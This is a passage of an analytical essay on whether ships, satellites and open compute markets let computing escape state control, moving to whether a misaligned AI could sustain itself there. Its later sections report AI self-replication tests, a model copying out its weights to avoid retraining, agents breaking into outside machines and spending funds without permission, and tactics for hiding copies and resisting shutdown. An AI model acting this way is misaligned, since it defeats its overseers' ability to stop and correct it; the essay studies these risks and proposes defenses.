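Smuggling is the strongest evidence that governments have less control over chips than the small number of manufacturers suggests. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The true figure is very uncertain because the estimate rests partly on guesses about undetected cases. But NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China.

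A 100-megawatt fleet of 40,000 GPUs that lost 9 percent of its chips each year would need 3,600 replacements annually. Bloomberg reported that smugglers once sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia within six months (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). That many chips, if compatible, would supply the fleet's replacements for more than two years. Export controls alone therefore probably couldn't keep a well-funded venture of that size from getting chips. The venture would still depend on the same few factories, though, because they make the smuggled chips too.

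Second-hand chips could supply a smaller operation for years. Sixteen used H100s can hold one copy of a trillion-parameter model, and data centers will sell or scrap far more than that as they upgrade. Exporting a controlled chip can require a license whether it is new or used, but selling one within the United States is not an export. If nobody made new chips, the supply of used ones would eventually run out, but that could take a decade or more.

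Gaming cards are even harder to control, since people already own tens of millions of them. They are the best argument that open compute markets need not depend on chip suppliers, at least for small models that fit on one card. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 40 of them, and it would run very slowly if the cards were connected over home internet. The owners would also have to be willing to rent out their cards.

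Chinese chip production weakens American control more than it helps anyone escape state control altogether. Selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China does not appear to have slowed the country's push to make its own AI hardware, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). The proposed MATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and require American permission to service restricted machines there. If China still succeeds in making its own AI chips, a venture that Washington had cut off might buy them, but Beijing could later cut off the venture too.

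A satellite operator might try to make its own chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has proposed a giant chip factory called Terafab. It could free SpaceX from waiting for production capacity at TSMC, but it would need lithography machines from ASML and would take years to build. It would also be on land, where the government could order it to stop supplying the satellites.

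## Protection by a willing state, and whether other states would act

A government that can cut off a venture's chips can also choose to protect the venture. Someone who wants to keep a computer out of one state's reach can therefore try to avoid every state or find one willing to shelter it. Sealand and the Del Complex barge are examples of the first approach. Finding a willing state attracts less attention, but it usually protects the computer much better.

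### A stateless barge and a sheltered one

A barge 500 nautical miles from land could run a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers. If the barge has no flag, any warship may board it, and no government has a clear right to complain. If it flies the flag of a state that refuses to act, the hacking gives foreign warships no right to board it, and the flag state might retaliate if one did.

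A sheltered barge is still within the flag state's reach, so it doesn't support the escape argument's third premise, that no state can stop the facility. That does little to help the hospitals. Their governments can at least negotiate with the flag state, which has trade, embassies and perhaps hospitals of its own to protect. They would have no such leverage over a stateless owner. Even so, the sheltered barge is the greater danger if the flag state intends to keep its promise of protection, because navies could easily stop a stateless one.

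Whether a state keeps protecting a facility under pressure depends on its reasons for protecting it. A lenient state, which sells registrations for the fees and may know little about what its ships do, will usually give way. A hostile state wants the facility to keep running, perhaps because it harms a rival.

### Flags of convenience at sea

A flag of convenience is the flag of a state that a ship's owner has no real connection to but chooses for its low fees or loose rules. More than 44 percent of the world's shipping tonnage sails under the flags of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, according to The Conversation's *Over the past six years governments proposed launching over one million satellites*.

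Other states have tried for decades to limit flags of convenience. As von der Dunk (2012) recounts in *Towards ‘Flags of Convenience’ in Space?*, a 1958 treaty required a "genuine link" between ship and state, and the 1982 convention added a long list of the flag state's duties. He finds that the problem has persisted. A 1986 treaty would have defined the link more strictly, but too few states ratified it for it to take effect. Shipping companies and their customers benefit from low costs, so many governments have had little reason to press the matter.

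Some flag states have agreed in advance to limit the protection they give ships that may be carrying dangerous cargo. In 2004 Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the three largest flags of convenience, signed agreements that let the United States ask to board their ships on suspicion of carrying nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. If Liberia does not answer within two hours, the United States may board. The three states would probably make similar agreements for a data center that the United States considered dangerous.

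### Whether space has an equivalent

A satellite owner has less choice of registry than a shipowner, because only a launching state may register a satellite. But a state can become a launching state by "procuring" a launch, and the treaties do not define that word. A company could set up in a lenient country, buy a launch on someone else's rocket and ask that country to register the satellite. *Complications*, part of an online catalog of space objects, describes disputes in which launching states appear to have ignored their duty to agree on which of them will register a satellite.

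Von der Dunk thinks states will be careful mainly because of the 1972 Liability Convention. It requires launching states to pay for damage by a private satellite, with no upper limit, whereas a shipowner normally pays for the damage a ship does. States can recover some of the money from the company, but in 2012 many national laws limited how much. France could recover up to €60 million per launch from Arianespace, its main launch company, and the highest limit von der Dunk cites from an American license was $261 million. The state would have to pay anything above the limit, so a government that registered dangerous satellites cheaply would risk its own money.

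This liability is a good reason to expect a state to take care over collisions and falling debris, but it gives little reason to expect care over computing, because the state would probably owe nothing if a model running on the satellite emptied people's bank accounts. A small country might also accept unlimited liability because it could never pay a large claim.

In 2012, von der Dunk saw no flags of convenience in space, but he thought the risk would grow as more states became involved. He noted that even Sea Launch, which held American licenses, had put its launch platform and control ship under Liberia's flag. He proposed copying the "genuine link" rule into space law before any state had income from such flags to protect. The rule achieved little at sea, so it would need stronger enforcement to achieve much in orbit.

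The closest thing to a flag of convenience in space today is the choice of which state files for a satellite system's radio frequencies. Before a launch, a state files the planned system with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates frequencies. SpaceX has filed through the United States, Norway, Germany and, in October 2023, Tonga. The Tongan filing covered 29,998 satellites. The company E-Space was behind a filing for 337,320 satellites through Rwanda, though its chief executive spoke of launching "at least 30,000". The Conversation reports that Tonga also filed for 16 orbital slots in the 1980s, obtained nine and leased them to foreign operators for millions of dollars.

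Such a filing doesn't change which state has jurisdiction over the satellite, but it can leave one state responsible for the satellite and another for its frequencies. Each may then assume that the other is supervising the operator.

A lenient state can license an operator but can't guarantee it access to customers in other countries. Foreign governments license about a quarter of the satellite systems approved under the main American satellite rules, according to Mondaq's *FCC seeks comment on satellite market access reciprocity*. These operators can serve Americans without a full American license, but they still need the FCC's approval. TechFreedom (2026), a Washington think tank, called for severe limits on this route and put "foreign" in quotation marks. If the FCC agrees, a license from a lenient state will be worth less to any operator that wants American customers.

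A large operator hardly needs to look for a willing state, since the United States already protects its own companies' satellites. A single company, launching from one country, owns most of the more than 14,000 active satellites, according to the abstract of a paper by Muhammad Rabeet Ali (*Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Pultarova reports in *Private companies could ruin the night sky for the entire world* (2026) that international law gives other countries no way to stop a project the FCC has approved.

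Protecting a data center also gives the United States control over it. During the conflict between Iran and the United States, pressure from Washington led commercial satellite operators to stop selling images of the region, according to The Space Review's *Space race or space divide*. Similar pressure could cause customers of an orbital data center to lose service.

### The raid on the REM platform

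Pirate radio is the best historical test of whether states close a legal gap once they care about it. In the 1960s, private companies put radio stations just outside territorial waters to avoid laws that reserved the airwaves for public broadcasters.

The Dutch company Reclame Exploitatie Maatschappij (REM) built a platform on legs six miles off the resort of Noordwijk. It began radio broadcasts on July 29, 1964, and television on August 12, according to offshoreradio.info's *REM eiland*. The stations carried advertising, which Dutch law forbade public broadcasters to carry. According to offshoreradio.info's *REM Island Project* (2023), the stations set off a debate in the Dutch press about whether a state could act against an artificial island outside its waters.

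Parliament answered with a ten-article law, Staatsblad's *Wet installaties Noordzee* (1964), dated December 3. It applied Dutch criminal law to anyone who committed an offense on an installation fixed to the Dutch part of the North Sea's continental shelf. It also let the government extend other Dutch laws to such installations by decree, provided it sent parliament a bill within three months to replace each decree. The preamble described the law as a stopgap until states agreed on international rules.

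Marines boarded the platform on December 17 and ended the broadcasts, less than five months after they began. Wikipedia's *REM Island* dates the law to December 12 and describes it as making the seabed Dutch territory. The official text has the earlier date and contains no territorial claim, which shows that a state can act without claiming territory.

The owners collected nine million guilders from their insurers, according to offshoreradio.info's *OTERM never got off the ground*. A year later the radio station returned as a legal broadcaster called TROS.

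### Laws against suppliers and advertisers

The Dutch law covered structures fixed to the seabed, but most pirate stations were on ships. On January 22, 1965, the Council of Europe opened an agreement for signature in Strasbourg under which states would punish their own citizens, and anyone on their territory, for running or helping an offshore station. Help included repairing its equipment, bringing it food or crew, making its programs, and buying advertisements on it. The agreement did not give anyone the right to board a foreign ship.

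Britain took more than two years to comply. Radio Caroline had begun broadcasting from a ship off the English coast in March 1964, and about ten stations followed, with millions of listeners. The Labour government, which had a tiny majority until the election of March 1966, was reluctant to anger those listeners. That June, one radio station owner shot another dead in a quarrel over a station on an old wartime fort, and the government introduced a bill that summer.

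The Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act took effect on August 15, 1967. Under it, people in Britain who supplied, staffed or advertised on an offshore station could be imprisoned for up to two years. All the stations around Britain except Radio Caroline had closed by then, because they depended on British advertisers. Six weeks later the BBC opened Radio 1, a pop music station, and hired many of the pirates' presenters.

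Radio Caroline moved its supply base to the Netherlands, which had not yet joined the Strasbourg agreement. It stayed on the air until March 1968, when a Dutch towing company it had not paid took its two ships away. The Netherlands was also home to Radio Veronica, a popular ship-based station that had been broadcasting since 1960. In 1971 people connected with Veronica arranged an arson attack on a rival's ship, which increased pressure on the Dutch government to act. The Dutch ban took effect on September 1, 1974, almost ten years after the raid on REM.

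Veronica closed the day before. Caroline, which had returned by then, moved back to the English coast and kept operating with secret supply runs. Its ship sank in 1980, and the station returned on another in 1983. In August 1989, Dutch officials boarded that ship in international waters and removed much of its equipment, but Caroline was back on the air within weeks. A British law giving officials the power to board such ships took effect in January 1991, two months after Caroline's last offshore broadcast. Caroline now broadcasts legally from land.

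A station could also last for years if the nearest state tolerated it. The Voice of Peace broadcast from a ship off Israel from 1973 until its founder ran out of money in 1993.

Article 109 of the law of the sea convention, adopted in 1982, went further than the Strasbourg agreement. It allows any state where people can receive an unauthorized broadcast, or where the broadcast interferes with authorized radio, to arrest the broadcasters on the high seas and seize their equipment. This applies even if the ship has a valid flag. States were willing to override a flag's protection to stop pop music broadcasts, but the article took effect only in 1994, after most of the pirate stations had gone.

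The article would not cover an offshore data center, because it concerns broadcasts to the general public, and a model's answers go to individual customers. States could write a similar rule for computing, but it would bind only the states that agreed to it.

Laws against suppliers quickly ended most of the pirate radio stations without the use of a navy. The same approach could work against a floating data center. A government could forbid its people to sell the operator chips, satellite service or insurance, or to buy its computing. The data center has two advantages over the stations. Its customers can hide, while a station's advertisers had to be public for their ads to work. A wave-powered node can also wait years for a part, while a crewed ship needs food and water every few weeks. But the node needs a satellite company to carry every answer, whereas the stations could broadcast straight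 to listeners.

### Stateless submarines

The United States closed another gap within about two years. Cocaine smugglers had begun using homemade boats that ride almost entirely below the surface, and American forces caught one in the Pacific in November 2006. When the Coast Guard approached such boats, the crews often sank them, along with the cocaine and other evidence.

The Drug Trafficking Vessel Interdiction Act, which President George W. Bush signed in October 2008, made it a crime to operate a stateless submersible or semi-submersible vessel in international waters with the intent to evade detection. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that there were any drugs. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Defendants objected that their voyages had no connection with the United States, but a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2011. The law has made convictions easier, but smugglers still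 build the boats.

The law might already apply to some computers at sea. Its definition of a semi-submersible covers uncrewed craft that operate with most of the hull under water, which fairly describes Panthalassa's nodes. A company that registers its nodes or fits them with working tracking equipment would have a defense. Someone who deployed unregistered nodes and tried to hide them could face prosecution, whatever the chips were used for.

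### The tanker boardings of 2025 and 2026

Russia's "shadow fleet" consists of aging tankers with obscure owners that carry oil in ways meant to avoid Western sanctions. Many have flown flags they had no right to use. The International Maritime Organization has counted 587 ships of all kinds with false flags, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026). Western navies began boarding suspect tankers in 2025, and the United States also targeted ships carrying Venezuelan and Iranian oil.

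| Date | Tanker | Boarded by | Nationality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 11, 2025 | *Kiwala* | Estonia | no valid flag, according to Estonia | released after about two weeks |
| September 27, 2025 | *Boracay* | France | claimed Benin | released within a week, captain charged |
| December 10, 2025 | *Skipper* | United States | falsely flew Guyana's flag | seized |
| January 7, 2026 | *Marinera* | United States | disputed | seized |
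| June 14, 2026 | *Smyrtos* | Britain | Cameroon's flag | seized |
| August 2026 | *Toa Payoh* | Italy, for the EU | claimed Cameroon | inspected |
| August 30, 2026 | *Sun* | EU | suspected false flag | inspected |
| December 1, 2026 | *Soufia 1* | Spain, for the EU | none | released |

The EU boardings rest on the right to check a ship's nationality. The EU gave that task to its Mediterranean mission, Operation Irini, in 2026 and later to Operation Atalanta in the Indian Ocean, Schuler (2026) reports in *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*. The master of the *Toa Payoh* at first refused to cooperate, so Italian sailors arrived by helicopter for what The Maritime Executive's *Italian Forces Board Falsely-Flagged Shadow Fleet Tanker* describes as a brief visit. Britain went further and seized the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel, according to The Maritime Executive's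 *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). Commandos slid down ropes from helicopters onto the 244-meter ship before dawn, Morgan (2026) writes in *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement*.

The tanker *Soufia 1* shows the limits of the European approach. Although it was under sanctions, Spanish sailors confirmed that it had no nationality, photographed its papers and let it go. The mission said what it learned could support new sanctions or action in the tanker's next port. A European navy might treat a stateless data center the same way.

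Russia objects to the boardings, and President Vladimir Putin called the *Boracay* operation piracy. The dispute over the *Marinera* was sharper. The US Coast Guard had tried to stop the tanker, then called *Bella 1*, near Venezuela in December 2025. As the ship fled across the Atlantic, the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull and Russia added the ship to its register. The United States said the ship was stateless because it had been flying a false flag, and seized it between Iceland and Britain. Russia replied that no state may use force against a ship properly registered in another state. Both governments had a legal argument, because the law of the sea convention forbids a ship to change flags during a voyage unless its ownership or registry really changes.

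On December 4, 2026, about 40 countries met in Paris. France, Britain and more than 20 partners agreed to step up boardings and inspections of tankers in Russia's shadow fleet, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). Noovo Info's *Les Européens «déterminés» à renforcer la lutte contre la «flotte fantôme» russe* (2026) reports that the participants also agreed to extend sanctions to maritime services and the tankers' captains. Europe used the same method against pirate radio in 1965.

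### Reasons to doubt that states would act

EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* is skeptical of the Paris agreement, which creates no new legal power. Navies have seized more than a dozen tankers in 2026, about one for every fifty of the 677 on the EU's sanctions list. Germany signed the statement, but two of its ministries are blocking each other over who should do the work. The EU's next sanctions need the approval of all 27 members. Progress has been this limited even though these governments regard the fleet as a direct threat and have had more than three years to respond.

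Pressure on stateless ships can also lead them to seek a state's protection. Ukraine warns that more tankers are switching to the Russian flag, and the Russian navy has begun escorting some of them. When Estonia tried to inspect the tanker *Jaguar* in May 2025, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace, and the ship continued to Russia. gCaptain's *Western Allies to Weigh More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russia's Shadow Fleet* (2026) warned that further boardings could increase tension with Moscow.

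The pirate stations never had a protector of this kind. The governments opposing them were mostly allies of one another, and no great power wanted Radio Caroline to stay on the air. Even so, the slowest important government took almost a decade to join the others. A powerful AI system changes much faster than a radio station, and the state sheltering it might gain a share of the computing, a weapon against its rivals, or tax revenue. If several governments each hoped to obtain such a system, they might compete to protect it.

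The precedents are also a biased sample, because people remember the gaps that states closed. Flags of convenience are still in use after almost seventy years of complaints. States cared about that gap too, but they did not agree on who should bear the burden of closing it.

### Which facilities would provoke a response

Governments acted fastest when they could see the harm, when it fell on them and when no strong state opposed them. The Dutch platform met all three conditions. The British stations' popularity delayed action against them, but violence sped it up. Popularity would also protect a data center with millions of satisfied customers in the countries that wanted to close it, as it protected Radio Caroline, at least until a serious incident.

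AI's role in causing harm is harder to detect than a pirate radio broadcast, which anyone with a receiver could hear. A victim of hacking may not know that a model was involved, let alone where it ran. A government would need good evidence before it asked its allies to board a ship, and the flag state could deny everything in the meantime. Enforcement would also be harder against many small targets, because one warship could deal with a barge but thousands of drifting nodes would keep a navy busy for years.

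A wave-powered node has no crew who could resist, be taken hostage or die, so a government could seize or sink one more easily, and with much less political backlash, than a tanker with 24 people aboard.

A stateless barge running a criminal hacking service would therefore probably not last long once a capable navy identified it. A ship under Panama's or Liberia's flag might last longer, because officials would first ask the flag state for permission to board, which it would probably grant. A Chinese or Russian ship doing the same thing could operate for years if its government denied the charge, and so could a satellite constellation, with even less risk of being boarded. Before risking a war over a great power's satellites, other states would have to agree on the danger despite that power's denials.

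## Whether a misaligned AI could sustain itself on such compute

The hidden and protected computers discussed so far have human owners, whom some government can question, arrest or bargain with. A misaligned AI has no nationality and no body to arrest, so a state would lose one of its four targets, the people who own and run the computer. The AI would still need the other three (hardware, suppliers and communication links) and would have to get them by itself or by deceiving people.

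METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analyzed this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In its scenario, AI agents escape their developers' control, obtain money and machines, run more copies of themselves and evade shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to sufficiently capable agents doing this on a large scale, and researchers have since tested several of the steps. Such an AI needs a copy of a capable model, an income, machines to run on, a way to survive attempts to remove it, and room to grow.

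### Getting a copy and a machine

An agent running on an open-weight model can download another copy, as anyone can, but an agent running on a closed model would have to steal the weights (the file of trained parameters) from a developer that guards them.

Some agents would not need to run their own copy of a model. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, points out that services such as Venice.ai already sell answers from open-weight models for cryptocurrency, without requiring an account. An agent that buys its answers consists of little more than instructions, some memory and the keys to its money, so it can move to another machine quickly. If the seller cuts it off, it stops working until it finds another seller.

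In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built RepliBench, a set of tests that measure the skills an AI needs to replicate itself. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money and compute, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running there. The tasks include simplified versions of passing a financial service's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud company. In 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

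AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the groups over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and compute, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate in the real world.

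RepliBench scores each skill separately, but a real attempt needs them all in sequence, which is one reason for caution. An agent with a 90 percent success rate on each of ten steps would complete all ten only about 35 percent of the time. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) still estimates a model's ability to replicate by combining its scores on separate steps.

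A May 2026 test by Palisade Research covered the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a second machine and install a working AI model on it. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | What it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
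| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | a Qwen model | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | a Qwen model | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | a Qwen model | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | a Qwen model | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | a Qwen model | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | itself | 33% | 27% |

The highest figure, 81 percent, is for installing a different model rather than self-replication. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model instead. The Qwen models copied themselves. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy carried out the next break-in, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

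However, the researchers had made the break-ins easy. Each target had a single simple flaw, no defenses and a suitable GPU, and the agents knew where to find it. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with enough GPU memory would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet, but they did not test that step.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates autonomous replication as "speculative". The two studies it reviewed on the subject had conflicting results, and neither showed an AI sustaining itself without people. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the Palisade test. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how to detect rogue AI from public information, concluded that agents could not yet replicate fully on their own with public techniques. The Palisade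 test shows that they can do so against weak targets in a prepared setting, but it does not show whether they can on the open internet.

### Whether agents would try

The agents in the Palisade test were following instructions. By late 2025, AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, but models have tried to in experiments that gave them a strong reason. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Claude 3 Opus, which researchers had trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control group.

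More recent agents have taken over outside machines without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a several-day break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

An AI might also stay within the company that developed it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without any public notice.

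An agent hidden inside its developer's data center would already have a model and some of the best machines in the world, with the developer paying for both. It would give up a great deal by moving to a barge or a rented gaming computer.

### Earning a living

Outside its developer's data center, an AI would have to pay for its machines or steal them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence. At the first level, an agent can use tools but a person pays its costs. At the second, it covers its own costs. At the third, it can also copy itself to new machines, so losing one does not end it. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own methods when conditions change. To reach the second level, an agent has to meet this condition over a period such as a week:

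expected income ≥ cost of the model + tools + servers + payment fees + failed attempts

Few AI agents have publicly come close to earning enough to pay for their own compute. Qu and colleagues cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, an older NVIDIA chip that can run the smallest of their successful models, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. The blogging agent could just have covered the lowest price. At the rates Air and colleagues give, the 16 H100s needed for a trillion-parameter model would cost between $6,700 and $10,800 a week.

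Agents have become much better at paid work since then. In April, Qu and colleagues used an early result from the Remote Labor Index, in which the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent. But the agents don't have to find these projects themselves, so their scores don't show whether they could find clients, get paid and make a profit for months without help.

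A misaligned AI might earn more through crime. METR estimated in 2024 that rogue agents with 5 percent of the market for business email scams, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the prices Air and colleagues give, $100 million would rent between 2,900 and 4,600 H100s for a year. That is many times Akash's supply, so an AI spending that much would have to rent most of its machines elsewhere.

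*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model spent cryptocurrency from someone's wallet without permission in June. The model was updating a trading app and could not get free tokens to test it. The tokens it spent were for a test network and had little real value. It used them for its assigned task, and nothing suggests that it was trying to support itself.

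### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, a live experiment with agents that hold their own money, came closer to testing whether agents can support themselves. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, which rents out machines with secure enclaves, created the experiment. Each agent has a token that people can buy. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can produce two "children" when its tokens reach a total value of $500,000. If the value falls too low, the agent "dies" and its remaining money returns to its parent.

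The agents promote themselves on social media. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), which summarizes a study of the experiment by Hu and Rong, emphasizes that markets and online attention select the agents, whereas most experiments would use a fixed test. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* goes further, citing Spore.fun as a case of agents paying for their own inference with "no human able to reach in and stop them".

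People did much more for these agents than that description suggests. They wrote the rules and the software, and token holders voted on what the children would be like. An agent's survival depended on how much speculators would pay for its token, which is a poor measure of whether it could sell useful work. The machines' owners could still turn them off, even with the agents running in enclaves. In later work on "sovereign agents", Hu and Rong argue that autonomy depends on infrastructure as well as the model's ability, and people provided the infrastructure here.

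Someone who releases an agent to make money also has a reason to keep some control over it. Qu and colleagues expect early agents to share a wallet with their developer, or to pay part of their profits into one. If all the money is in a shared wallet, the developer can empty it to stop the agents from paying for machines.

### Surviving and growing

An AI that spreads has to start new copies faster than people shut them down, a condition Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. In the Palisade test, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, which Air and colleagues compare with the ten days a typical organization takes to detect an intruder.

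The comparison makes shutdown look hopeless because it assumes that there is always another machine to take. If copies of a trillion-parameter model doubled every hour, they would fill all 250 of Akash's idle GPUs in about four hours, even if every one were an H100. After that, the AI could add copies only by finding machines elsewhere.

Fast growth also attracts attention. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning as possible signs of a spreading AI, though the first two are common in ordinary AI work. *Signals in the Noise* predicts that early attempts will leave obvious traces, while a more capable agent might act slowly to avoid notice. Growing slowly would leave the agent with less computing power, however.

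### Where it would go

| Need | Ordinary clouds and hacked machines | Open compute markets | Ships and satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | download or theft | download or theft | the same, but over a slower link |
| Payment | usually a card and an identity; none for hacked machines | cryptocurrency | a contract with the operator |
| Machines in December 2026 | millions of AI chips | hundreds of GPUs on Akash, more on other networks | a few small test systems |
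| Surviving shutdown | new accounts or new victims | the job can move, but a public ledger may show where | depends on who commands the facility |
| Growth | limited mainly by money and detection | limited by the number of suitable machines | needs factories, ports or rockets |

One clear advantage of open markets for an AI is that it can rent a machine without meeting anyone or proving that it is a person. Ordinary clouds have far more machines, and an AI could use them if it got past their identity checks. Hacked machines cost nothing, but their owners may notice. An AI could use all three and keep a few copies on an open market in case the cloud companies found the rest.

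An AI would need human firms to build, launch and service a ship or satellite. It might hire them through a company whose directors did not know who was giving the orders. But the work would take years, and banks, insurers and licensing officials would have many chances to ask who owned the company.

Renting time on somebody else's satellite would be much easier for a misaligned AI than having its own. But the AI would then be an ordinary customer, and the operator could delete its job, as a cloud company could.

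### Who commands a ship or satellite

The greater risk at sea and in orbit is that an AI gains control of an existing facility, meaning the power to decide what the computers run, steer the vessel or satellite, and shut it down. On a crewed ship, the master and the owner share this control, and the crew can refuse an order or unplug the computers. A satellite or wave-powered node has no crew, so whoever can send it valid commands controls it in practice, regardless of who holds its license or registration.

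An AI might not have to steal this computing power. A million satellites are too many to manage by hand, so an operator might let an AI model decide where to send jobs, how to avoid collisions and which faults to fix. A model from SpaceX's AI laboratory could help run the satellites that it runs on. If that model were misaligned, SpaceX might be relying on it to carry out an order to shut itself down.

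An operator can avoid this by letting only people issue the shutdown command and sending it through a channel that the AI cannot use or change. It could also require two separate teams to approve any replacement of the command keys. The timer that shuts a satellite down when valid commands stop arriving would help only if the AI could not send those commands itself.

An AI that locked out its operator could use the satellites only until they wore out, because it could not launch replacements. Governments could also try to cut its links to the ground, as they could with a defiant human operator. Without any link, the AI could keep computing but could not trade, hack or persuade anyone. Human accomplices might restore a link, so governments would have to keep the AI cut off until the satellites failed.

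### Could small copies wait?

People who worry most about rogue AI argue that a scattered population of AI copies would be very hard to eradicate. Air and colleagues stress that no single point of control could shut it down, so defenders would have to disable every copy. METR thought that agents that competently used known anonymity methods could probably hide most of their computing sites. Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model takes only about a millionth of the world's AI computing power, and storing one takes none. An AI could therefore keep a few copies running, store others and wait for better chips or less watchful defenders. It would have to keep at least one copy running, because a stored copy can't restart itself.

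Skeptics reply that such compute adds little to the danger. An AI that can hide among the millions of customers of ordinary cloud companies has little reason to move to a small, open market that publishes its leases, or to a satellite that governments track. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. The tests that came closest to independent replication used ordinary servers, and ordinary cloud companies also have the most machines. Open markets could matter more if cloud companies became much better at finding rogue agents, or if token rewards attracted hundreds of thousands of suitable GPUs.

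The skeptics also doubt that small copies could accomplish much. A rogue AI with 10,000 H100s would have less than a thousandth of the world's AI chips. Defenders could use some of the rest to find and fix the flaws it relied on, and governments could restrict sales of new GPUs. An AI running on hidden chips would also fall further behind frontier developers every year. It could download newer open-weight models, but they might not share its aims, so upgrading could give a rival control of its machines.

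Model developers have lowered the priority of this risk, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the list of abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a category that does not hold up releases. These changes are weak evidence that the danger is small, since stricter rules could delay the companies' own products.

One or two Rubin racks could run a few thousand agents. More compute would help defenders win a research race, but it would not by itself stop these agents from doing serious damage, because they would need to attack only one neglected system among the many that defenders must protect. The argument that small copies are harmless is therefore weaker than the argument that they do not need ships or satellites.

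### What would settle it

The most useful test would require agents to find their own machines, pay for them and survive for weeks against defenders trying to remove them. If copies disappeared faster than they spread, even with capable models, the case that AIs could form an uncontrollable population would be much weaker. Separate trials could measure whether agents make a profit over several months without human help. Satellite operators could run drills to test whether their staff can regain command from an AI that manages the system.

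Cloud companies and open compute markets could help settle whether exotic compute matters by publishing how long unauthorized programs keep running on their machines after someone reports them. If programs lasted much longer on open markets, those markets would be a more valuable refuge for a misaligned AI than their size suggests.

Realistic tests can endanger people who aren't part of them. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A sealed imitation of the internet would be safer, but Uuk and colleagues warn that results from artificial settings may not carry over to the real world.
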